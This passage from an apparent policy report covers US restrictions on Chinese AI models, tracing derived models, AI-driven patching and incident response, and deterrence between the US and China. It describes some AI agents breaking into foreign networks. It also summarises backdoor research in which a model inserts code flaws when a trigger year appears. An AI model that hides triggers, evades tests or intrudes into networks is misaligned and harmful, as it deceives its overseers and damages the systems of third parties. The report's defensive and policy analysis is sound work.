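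| Bar from critical infrastructure | A fault or intrusion that cuts off power, water or payments | Problems in ordinary businesses and homes |
| Bar outright | Most harm to American users, and dependence on Chinese suppliers, where people obey | Use by people who ignore the ban |

Tests are most useful when they cover the whole system. A bank could run a model's weights on its own servers, block outgoing traffic, plant hostile instructions in sample emails to see whether the model follows them, and have a separate program check any code the model writes. Blocking outgoing traffic would prevent most data leaks, whichever country the model came from.

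A ban for critical infrastructure would have to specify which functions it covers. A power company's billing chatbot is a nuisance when it fails, but a fault in software that controls the grid could black out a city.

An outright ban would be the hardest to enforce, because the weights are free to download and many Americans already have copies. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says a ban could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. A ban would also have denied Hugging Face the model it used to investigate its breach. Chan and CNAS's Daniel Remler prefer procurement rules that discourage government suppliers from using Chinese AI, together with published findings about the risks.

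### The rules in force

The main federal order names only DeepSeek and applies only to civilian agencies. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

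The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that contractors with the relevant clause in a civilian contract must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in the work. They have three business days to report any use they find.

The department did not publish the order until 20 October, almost three months after it took effect. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) says agencies had 60 days from the signing to request an exception, which puts the deadline at 22 September. Agencies may have received the order privately in July, but a supplier that first learned of it from the public notice was too late to ask its agency to seek an exception.

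Homeland Security's stated reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's app and online service, which collect personal details and send what users type to China. A copy of the weights on an agency's own server would not do this unless someone gave it an outside connection. The department also warned that the models themselves may contain malware, but the evidence it cited was research on security holes in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate software. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* adds a concern about inaccurate, biased or harmful answers.

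The order probably stops little direct use, since many agencies had already blocked the app. In June 2025, FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reported that the Agriculture Department knew of one attempt to open DeepSeek since that January. The rule on other companies' products is more likely to have an effect, because an agency may not know that a supplier's software uses DeepSeek. But the order does not mention Z.ai or Moonshot, so an agency can still buy software built on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking than DeepSeek's models.

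Separate laws cover military and intelligence systems. The defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the investment fund behind it, and restricts defense contractors' use of it. The intelligence provisions bar "the DeepSeek application, or any successor" from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. They allow exceptions for research and national security. The wording of the intelligence ban may not cover products that other companies build on DeepSeek's weights, but the Homeland Security order does cover them.

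TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that China's foreign ministry responded to the order by objecting to what it calls the "over-generalization of national security". The complaint has some merit where the order cites risks common to all online AI services, but it is weaker on Chinese law, which gives the authorities wide access to data that companies in China hold.

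### The House committees' inquiry

Two House committees want much broader restrictions. The Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026 and published their report on 20 November. They obtained documents and briefings from three companies, met privately with agencies and researchers, and received classified briefings.

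Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. It said earlier that most of its AI work ran on American models and that it used Chinese ones only through approved providers in the United States. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, DoorDash told the committees that it had authorized and deployed several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

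Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which has owned Cursor since August, develops the Grok models, so Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch.

The committees found that Chinese models are already widely used, though much of this use is hard to track. They attributed the wide use mainly to low cost, easy customization and near-frontier performance, and conceded that no American open-weight model competes on price and ability. They also found that Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, that Beijing promotes open models to make other countries dependent, and that the security risks are growing.

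The three companies show that large American businesses use these models for real work, but not how common this is. Accounts of the inquiry don't mention investigators tracing a breach at any of the three to a Chinese model. The committees' case therefore depends mostly on what could happen, supported by the comparison with Huawei. In that case, Congress funded a $5 billion replacement program years after a House committee's 2012 warning.

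The main prohibitions among the report's 12 recommendations would keep all Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organizations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. Extending the federal ban beyond DeepSeek would bring GLM-5.3 under it. AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) describes a June 2025 bill that would similarly have barred all adversary AI from federal agencies.

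The committees also propose a national program to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. This would reduce dependence on China, and a model's country of origin determines who has influence over its developer and its next version. But attackers could download the resulting American models and train away their refusals, just as they can with Chinese ones.

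### The case for open models and the CNAS proposal

American technology companies took a more favorable view of open models in a letter of 27 July 2026. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Just Security, 2026; summary published by CNAS), Remler criticizes the letter for not mentioning China. He also quotes Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so it gains when more people use them.

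Leaving out China is defensible in an argument about openness in general, since a small company benefits from a cheap model it can alter, no matter which country it came from. Even the House committees acknowledged in their July letter to DoorDash that Chinese models can offer competitive ability at lower cost (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Leaving out China matters more when a company has to decide which developer to depend on for the next version.

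Remler wants the government to build up evidence that agencies and companies can use to manage the risks of Chinese models, while Washington acts directly against the models' developers. He rejects both banning the models and ignoring the risks. He says the developers rely on smuggled chips, foreign data centers and distillation. The Commerce Department has since acted on one of these with an interim rule, announced on 16 November, on Chinese companies' remote use of restricted chips.

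The CNAS approach has an advantage over the committees' bans because it distinguishes between models. An agency could find that one Chinese model resists hijacking and another doesn't, and could test American models the same way. But this approach requires a trusted tester, and CAISI has stopped publishing. A ban based on nationality requires no testing and is easier to write into a contract, although it works only if the buyer can find out where a model came from.

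### Why derived models are hard to trace

Suppose a bank buys a customer service program from a vendor. The vendor rents its language model from a second company, which downloaded Moonshot's Kimi, trained it further on customer conversations and renamed it. The second company did not have to tell Moonshot about the download. The bank's contract mentions only the vendor, and the bank may not have been told that the program uses Kimi.

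Cursor's customers were in a similar position. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Anysphere released Composer 2 as its own model and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi.

An investigator who can obtain a model's weights has a good chance of identifying the model it was built from, because further training usually changes each weight only slightly. But most companies sell access to a model without providing the weights. The investigator then has to infer the model's origin from its behavior, such as how it divides words into tokens or which political questions it avoids, and its developer can train away some of these behaviors.

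Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, is even harder to trace because the new model contains none of the original model's weights. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a version of Llama, an American model, on answers from its R1 model, and a third company may sell a product built on that version under its own name. The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could easily cover such a product, but it might also cover ordinary software whose programmers once asked DeepSeek for help. Contractors need a clearer definition to know what to look for.

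The public list of banned systems proposed in the 2025 bill would not cover renamed copies of those systems. Agencies would do better to require each supplier to declare its system's base model, any other models whose outputs were used to train it, and who runs the servers. A supplier could still lie, but that would be a false statement in a government contract.

### Hidden weaknesses in code

The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. The best-known evidence is a November 2025 CrowdStrike study of code written by DeepSeek's R1. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so any effect came from the model and not from filters on DeepSeek's service.

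Researchers gave R1 programming tasks and varied irrelevant details about the customer. When the prompts included no politically sensitive details, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2% when the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 refused about 45% of requests for software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing has banned.

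The study is good evidence that political details in a request can make R1's code worse, but it does not show that DeepSeek intended this. CrowdStrike suggested that the worse code could be a side effect of training the model to follow the Party's line, because a model that learns to treat certain groups negatively may also do so in unrelated work. The researchers found ordinary programming mistakes that any attacker could look for, but found no backdoor that someone in China could use at will.

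Few American companies mention Tibet when they ask for code, so the 19% rate of flawed code matters more to them than the increase when a prompt mentions Tibet. At that rate, a programmer who accepts five answers without checking has about a two-in-three chance of installing at least one flawed piece of code. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and its later models may do better or worse.

Anthropic's researchers showed in 2024 that a developer can deliberately build a backdoor into a model. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has built such a backdoor, but a test that found none would not rule one out. If one request in 10,000 contained the trigger, a tester who tried 1,000 typical requests would have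 only about a 10% chance of setting it off at least once.

Checking the code is therefore more practical than trying to prove the model harmless. Automated scanners and human reviewers can look for flaws in every program before anyone installs it. These checks also catch mistakes by American models and by people, though a well-hidden flaw could still get through.

### Using the patching window

Careful buyers can still be attacked with models they chose not to buy. The main defense is to use the capability lag to patch software before attackers get an open-weight model that can exploit its flaws.

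For Mythos Preview, that window lasted about 143 days. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders on 7 April 2026 through a program called Project Glasswing. On 14 August, Axios reported Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3. Z.ai's two-week delay puts that model's release at about 28 August.

In practice they had much less time to find flaws, because repairs also take time. By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the software's owner up to 90 days to fix it before making it public. If Mythos Preview found a flaw on 7 April, the owner had until 6 July to fix it, well before GLM-5.3's weights came out. But only flaws found in the first 53 days, through 30 May, were sure to reach the 90-day deadline before attackers could download GLM-5.3.

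#### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May about 50 partners, mostly organizations whose software many others rely on, had found the more than 10,000 flaws mentioned earlier, all rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model.

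Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It published more detail about these than about its partners' software:

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
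| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without fully checking them, at the maintainers' request. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws across all severities and knew of 97 patches, according to a copy of its dashboard on a mailing list at Openwall (2026).

Anthropic expected more patches, since most of the 90-day periods had barely begun, and it may have missed some that maintainers made without announcing them. But it acknowledged that maintainers could not keep up. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly. It said that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, which would make patching look faster than it was.

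Bruce Schneier, a security expert, is more skeptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he says that almost none of the dangerous flaws had been fixed and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. He also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but the secrecy leaves outsiders relying on the company's word.

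#### How much was fixed before GLM-5.3

Repairs were still far behind when the window closed. About five months into the program, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's totals with its public ledger. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, but readers can check his counts against the ledger.

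Either way, maintainers had fixed less than a fifth of what Anthropic reported. If the dashboard is right, the number of patches rose from 97 to 421 in roughly 100 days, or about three a day. At that pace, maintainers would need more than a year and a half to work through the reports already waiting. About 23,400 findings were not yet in the ledger, and an attacker with GLM-5.3 could search the same public code for them.

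These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers also tend to fix the worst flaws first. The figures don't cover the partners' own products, where companies with paid staff could fix flaws faster. Anthropic says business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they were this fast largely because they were repairing their own code.

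The head start therefore probably helped large companies most and volunteer projects least, even though many of those companies use the volunteer projects. More money for maintainers might help more during the next head start than a better tool for finding flaws. Anthropic is supporting one effort, through the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort reports of flaws.

The next window could be just as short. UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between closed models and their open equivalents, so a closed model that appears in January could have an open equivalent between May and August. Owners should start with systems that anyone on the internet can reach. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, limiting each account's access and keeping full logs also help against flaws that nobody has patched yet.

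### Responding to an incident

Some attacks and accidents will happen despite defenses. American plans for cyber incidents cover much of the response, but they are designed for human attackers who use tools. A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, put the FBI in charge of investigating major incidents, Homeland Security in charge of helping victims, and ODNI in charge of intelligence support. CISA now does most of Homeland Security's part. The AI Action Plan recommended adding AI to CISA's response playbooks, though mainly for incidents that affect AI systems.

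| Step | Owner in US plans | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The victim, with CISA watching civilian agencies' networks | No general duty yet for critical infrastructure to report |
| Identify the operator | FBI, with intelligence support from ODNI | Private copies leave no records with a developer |
| Identify the model | No clear owner | No agency has this as a standing public duty |
| Contain | The victim, with CISA's help | Nobody in Washington can switch off a copy abroad |
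| Warn allies | Shared among CISA, the FBI, the NSA and the State Department | No single office decides when to warn |
| Contact the foreign government | White House and State Department | The channel for AI incidents is new and untried |
| Decide on retaliation | The president | No published rule for an accident |

#### Detect

The victim usually sees the first signs, but other organizations benefit only if the victim reports them. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure companies to tell CISA about major incidents within 72 hours, once CISA completes the rule. Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026) lists a revised schedule of public meetings on that rule in mid-2026, so the rule was still unfinished then. China already requires such companies to report within an hour.

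The reporting form should include a question about whether the intruder seemed to be an AI agent. Otherwise CISA could file reports from ten victims of the same runaway system as ten unrelated break-ins.

#### Identify the model and operator

Investigators should save the contents of an affected machine's memory before anyone restarts it, because restarting may erase the agent's instructions. They should also look for configuration files, login keys for AI services and records of outgoing traffic. If the agent used an American company's service, the FBI can obtain that company's account records, but a Chinese developer has no duty to answer an American request.

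An incident report should state separately which company made the model, who operated it and who gave the orders. These parties may be from three different countries, and the company is often the easiest to identify. Officials under pressure could easily blame China for an incident just because it involved a DeepSeek model.

CAISI has tested many of the relevant models and would be a natural choice to identify them. It would need to keep reference copies of each model and examples of its behavior, and have staff available at night.

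#### Contain

The victim has to disconnect affected machines, cancel stolen logins and block the agent's route out of the network. An ARTEX agent can run about 1,500 more commands during an hour's wait for approval, so organizations should decide in advance which systems the night staff may disconnect without asking. A hospital's list would be much shorter than an online shop's, because disconnecting the wrong machine could harm a patient.

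CISA can order emergency measures at civilian agencies but mostly advises private companies. If the agent runs on rented computers in the United States, the hosting company can shut it down. If it runs in another country, the U.S. government needs help from that country's police or from the operator.

#### Warn allies

Officials can warn allies before anyone knows who is responsible for an attack, because allies can use the attacker's internet addresses, the name of the harness and a description of the stolen logins right away. CISA, the NSA and the FBI often publish such details jointly with foreign partners.

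The record from autumn 2026 suggests that public warnings come too late for fast campaigns. The FBI issued its ARTEX alert more than two weeks after Vapor Panda's campaign had ended. Officials may have warned some targets privately before then, but other organizations had nothing to act on. A short notice within a day, marked as provisional, would have been more useful to them than a complete alert a month later.

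#### Contact the foreign government

Contacting the foreign government is most urgent when the incident may be an accident, because the developer may be the only party able to stop its agent. American officials could use the AI-incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September. In their first message, they should request a specific action, such as shutting down a group of servers, and leave blame for later.

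#### Decide on retaliation

The president already has legal authority to impose sanctions. Executive Order 13694 declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015, and the president extended it in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026). The order lets the Treasury freeze the property of foreigners responsible for certain cyber activity whose "purpose or effect" is serious harm. Because this wording covers effect as well as purpose, the government may not have to prove intent, so it could perhaps sanction a lab over an accident.

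Sanctioning a foreign lab for an accident would usually be a mistake, because a lab that expects sanctions for admitting one has good reason to stay silent while its agent is still running. Washington could instead reserve sanctions for a developer that hides an incident, refuses to stop its system or repeatedly ignores the same fault. If a government ordered the attack, the usual responses to hacking apply, including criminal charges, sanctions and cyber operations. If criminals used a downloaded model, the response should target them, and punishing the company that published the weights would not stop them.

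An investigation may take weeks, but pressure to respond can build within hours. Officials can disconnect systems, warn allies and demand a shutdown within the first day, before they know who was responsible. Retaliation is much harder to reverse, so it should wait until investigators can name the operator and say how confident they are.

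## Deterring a rival government or reaching agreement with it

Sanctions and other retaliation come after the harm. A government might prefer to use threats or negotiation to persuade its rival not to build or release a dangerous system in the first place.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known plan for deterring rivals with threats, argues that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published, is now Meta's chief AI officer.

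Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can deter each other from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that had superintelligence could impose its will on every other state if it kept control of it, and would put everyone in danger if it didn't. Rivals would be worse off either way, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Every government can foresee this, so all should be deterred from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the major powers' position, and they say they are not advocating attacks.

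The paper sets out a ladder of possible attacks:

| Step | Examples | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones | Shows what the project is for |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, making chips fail more often | Spoils or slows training with no obvious culprit |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling cooling or a nearby power plant | Stops work, but the victim knows it was attacked |
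| Strike on a data center | Missiles against the building or its power supply | Destroys chips and may kill staff |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to other assets | Puts pressure on the whole government, at the risk of war |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect missiles to be unnecessary because hacking and bribing insiders are easier. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by building its data center underground. This could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still reach the site during construction.

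*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rival governments would have to work to keep their standoff stable. Each side has to know how a conflict could escalate, so that it doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. The paper recommends that governments build data centers far from cities, keep chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, and agree not to fortify their AI projects against attack. Governments also need a way to distinguish a bid for dominance from a data center that runs chatbots.

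### Whether the threat would work

A government will give up its project only if it expects to be stopped. Let p be the chance that a rival stops the project, V the value of success and C the cost of being stopped. The threat works if

p > V ÷ (V + C)

If success is worth nine times what failure costs, p has to exceed 90%. That is a lot to ask, because the rival must notice the project, recognize that it has crossed a line, decide to attack despite the risk of retaliation, and then delay the project for long enough. If each of those has an 80% chance, the chance of all four is only about 41%. To reach 90% overall, each would need a little over 97%. (The numbers are illustrative, and a saboteur can try again after a failed attack, but trying again is no use against a site it never found.)

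Visibility is the most promising of the four conditions. Satellites can find a site that draws hundreds of megawatts but cannot show what it is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using espionage to find that out, and they say a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That claim was fair in 2025, but a military project with no outside connections would be harder to penetrate.

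The threshold for attacking a rival's AI project is a more serious problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* is most concerned with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. But companies automate research gradually. MiniMax already claims that its model does a large part of its development work, and nobody proposes bombing the company. It is hard to say what percentage of automation would justify an attack. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, a rise from 50% to 60% to 80% gives rivals no obvious moment to act.

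Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. If a missile destroyed half of the imaginary site's 100,000 chips on day 45 of the 90-day training run, and the developer had a saved copy of the half-trained model elsewhere, the remaining chips would finish training on day 135. The attacker would have risked a war for a 45-day delay. A covert attack could cause a longer delay if the developer didn't notice it until the end of the run and had to start again. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, broke about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, and most estimates put the delay at two years or less.

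Delay matters more once AI research is automated. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that using AI to improve AI might speed up progress tenfold, in which case 45 days would bring more than a year of ordinary progress. At that rate, a rival that noticed a month late would have missed ten months' worth.

Carrying out a MAIM threat also risks retaliation, because the state making the threat has to attack first and its target can hit back. Under mutual assured destruction, by contrast, a state threatens to hit back if someone attacks it first. The United States faced a similar choice to MAIM's in the early 1960s, when officials considered crippling China's nuclear program. They could see the main sites and the threshold was very clear, but they did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

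The United States would also have more to lose if sabotage became normal. Leading American labs have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so they would offer more targets. They are also closer to superintelligence, which by the paper's logic gives Beijing a better reason to attack American projects than Washington has to attack Chinese ones. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and use it to argue against an American crash program for superintelligence. Some Chinese computing is outside China, and asking Norway, an American ally, to stop hosting ByteDance's chips would be simpler than sabotaging the building that houses them.

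*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual deterrence would prevent a race if it worked. It further objects that if AI projects become very hard to hack or infiltrate, missiles will be the only threat left, and the situation will be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues' original argument partly answers this objection. Even a well-guarded project depends on people whom a rival can bribe or blackmail, and a government can threaten something other than the data center. But they also want AI companies to improve their security so that terrorists can't steal model weights, and the guards and access rules that stop thieves will also stop saboteurs.

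### Careless projects

MAIM covers recklessness in principle, since it includes loss of control as a reason to attack. But most of the hazards from foreign AI described so far are much smaller and more ordinary, such as a company publishing a model that is good at hacking or forgetting to block an agent's access to the internet. Nobody would believe a threat to start a war over either, and once a model's weights are public, disabling a data center would not stop others from using it.

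A threat also works only if its target knows which behavior will trigger it. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A threat could not have deterred a Chinese lab in the same position, because the lab would not have known it was making an attack. Beijing could respond to a general threat by making its labs more careful, but it could equally tell them to be more secretive.

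Deciding how much risk counts as careless would also be hard. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk close to a limit set during the Manhattan Project, when the physicist Arthur Compton said he would accept a three-in-a-million chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. To show by testing alone that a failure is that rare, with 95% confidence, an assessor would need about a million trials without a failure, and nobody can run that many realistic trials of losing control of an AI system.

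Sabotage could even make a careless project more dangerous. A saboteur who corrupts training to make a model less capable can't be sure that the model will still refuse harmful requests, and a lab that loses months to an attack has a reason to skip tests. Training runs also fail without sabotage. The authors see this as useful cover for a saboteur, but a lab could also blame a rival for its own bug.

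So the scheme is better suited to deterring a late, visible bid for dominance than to addressing missing safeguards. Its most useful idea may be that states could accept inspection to avoid sabotage.

### What the two governments have said

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Both could easily agree to this because neither wanted a machine to launch its missiles. Their statement did not cover the warning and targeting software that informs the decision, and it included no way to check compliance.

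Both governments have been less willing to sign broader declarations on military AI. Both endorsed a general call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. The United States then issued its own declaration, which dozens of countries supported but China did not. At the next conference, in Seoul in 2024, the United States backed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China again did not. At a third conference, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of principles, but neither the United States nor China did, which brought the United States closer to China's largely unchanged position.

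Talks resumed in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI alongside trade. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this their first AI dialogue, but they had already held AI talks in Geneva. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before that month's summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

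The summit produced the dialogue and the incident channel mentioned in the previous section. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the Americans write "super intelligence" and promise another exchange "by November", while the Chinese write "AI" and promise one "in November".

#### What November produced

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

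Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement he described goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement includes it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. In its own account, China said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz.

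Even on Bessent's account, the pledge would permit a lot. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If one approval is enough, an officer could launch a swarm of drones that chose all their own targets and still keep the pledge. Trump seems not to have settled such questions. He told NBC that both leaders favored at least minimal limits, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

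Trump then announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", again without details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work. Press accounts of the trip mention no separate session of the dialogue and no exchange of testing methods, so the promised exchange may have been the leaders' conversation. As far as the public record shows, that conversation produced one spoken understanding and a plan to keep talking.

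Trump also told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports, which is in tension with the guardrails. The two positions are compatible if he objects mainly to international bodies. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he describes the United States and China as the only leading players. On that view, he could accept a private understanding with Xi but not an international inspectorate. China, at least officially, prefers nearly the opposite. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

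### How the threat looks from Beijing

China has a similar concern about American AI. Its minister of state security has published an article that names American models as a danger. Because his ministry catches foreign spies, it gains influence when people fear foreign technology, but so do the American agencies that warn about DeepSeek.

A Chinese official could make a good case from public evidence that American AI threatens China. The evidence includes the 2026 break-ins by American AI agents, the use of Claude in a spying campaign and reportedly in targeting in Iran, and American developers' weakened pledges to pause. A well-known American strategy paper also discusses how to sabotage a rival's data centers.

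Beijing also complains about matters that have little to do with safeguards, such as American export controls. The latest controls, on remote use of chips, came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) said that Washington should address the negative factors it had introduced. Cui Fan, a Beijing economist, told the same newspaper that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Beijing has largely understood American policy, which Bessent himself describes in similar terms.

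An American negotiator doesn't have to accept this account, but it affects what Beijing will sign. Beijing would immediately reject a rule that applied only to Chinese models, but it might accept one about agents that break into other countries' networks because, judging by the 2026 record, that rule would restrain American companies first.

### What they could agree next

#### Incident notice

An agreement between governments to tell each other about AI accidents requires the least inspection. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two countries could alert each other if, for example, an AI agent gained unauthorized access to computers in either one. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague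 Melanie Sisson says both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command.

Triolo's trigger is the more useful of the two because it gives the other side a chance to act before a hospital shuts down, but it would also produce more alerts, many of them trivial. Neither trigger would necessarily have covered the best-known incidents of 2026, whose publicly named victims were an American company and the Australian government. The two governments should therefore agree to report agents that enter any foreign network and to warn the affected country.

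Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Neither country's existing reporting rules fully require this. The channel would also need technical staff at both ends who can read a server log.

A government could cheat on an agreement to report AI accidents by keeping quiet, reporting late or blaming criminals, but it would risk exposure because the victim has its own records. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents with effects abroad. An AI accident leaves a less distinctive trace than radiation, so a government that hid one would run a smaller risk of being caught.

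If a hotline between Washington and Beijing fails, it will probably be because nobody answers. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Washington and Moscow have long tested their hotline every hour. Washington could at least exchange a test message with Beijing each week, which would soon show whether the channel works.

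#### Shared test methods

Bessent's proposed exchange on testing would show each side how hard the other tries to draw out a model's abilities, and therefore how much to trust the other's results.

The two governments could check each other's testing methods without revealing any secret model. Both could test an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, which both already have, and compare scores. A difference of a few points would be normal, as the published scores for GLM-5.2 show. If Chinese testers reported 5% where Americans found 24%, one side would be testing badly or hiding something.

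Cheating would mostly mean holding back. Either side could share only its second-best methods, or run the agreed tests properly on public models but carelessly on its own. A developer could also train a model on the shared questions, so each side should share its method but keep a set of questions private.

The American side also has a practical problem, because the obvious body to take part, the former CAISI, has no permanent leader. China could send CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab, both of which already run evaluations.

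#### Release rules for dangerous models

A more ambitious agreement would bar companies from publishing the weights of any model that scores above an agreed level on tests of hacking or biology, or make them wait until software owners had time to repair their software. Z.ai's two weeks would be far too short. Neither country has such a rule for its own companies.

Violations of an agreement restricting the publication of model weights would be easier to detect than hidden accidents or secret training runs, which leave far less evidence, because anyone can download and test published weights the same day. But detecting a violation doesn't undo it, so inspectors would have to see the model before its release.

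They could do this with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file of weights. The developer gives the model to an independent tester, the tester measures it, and both record the fingerprint. If the developer later publishes a file with the same fingerprint, it is the model the tester examined. If even one number in the file has changed, the fingerprint will almost certainly be different.

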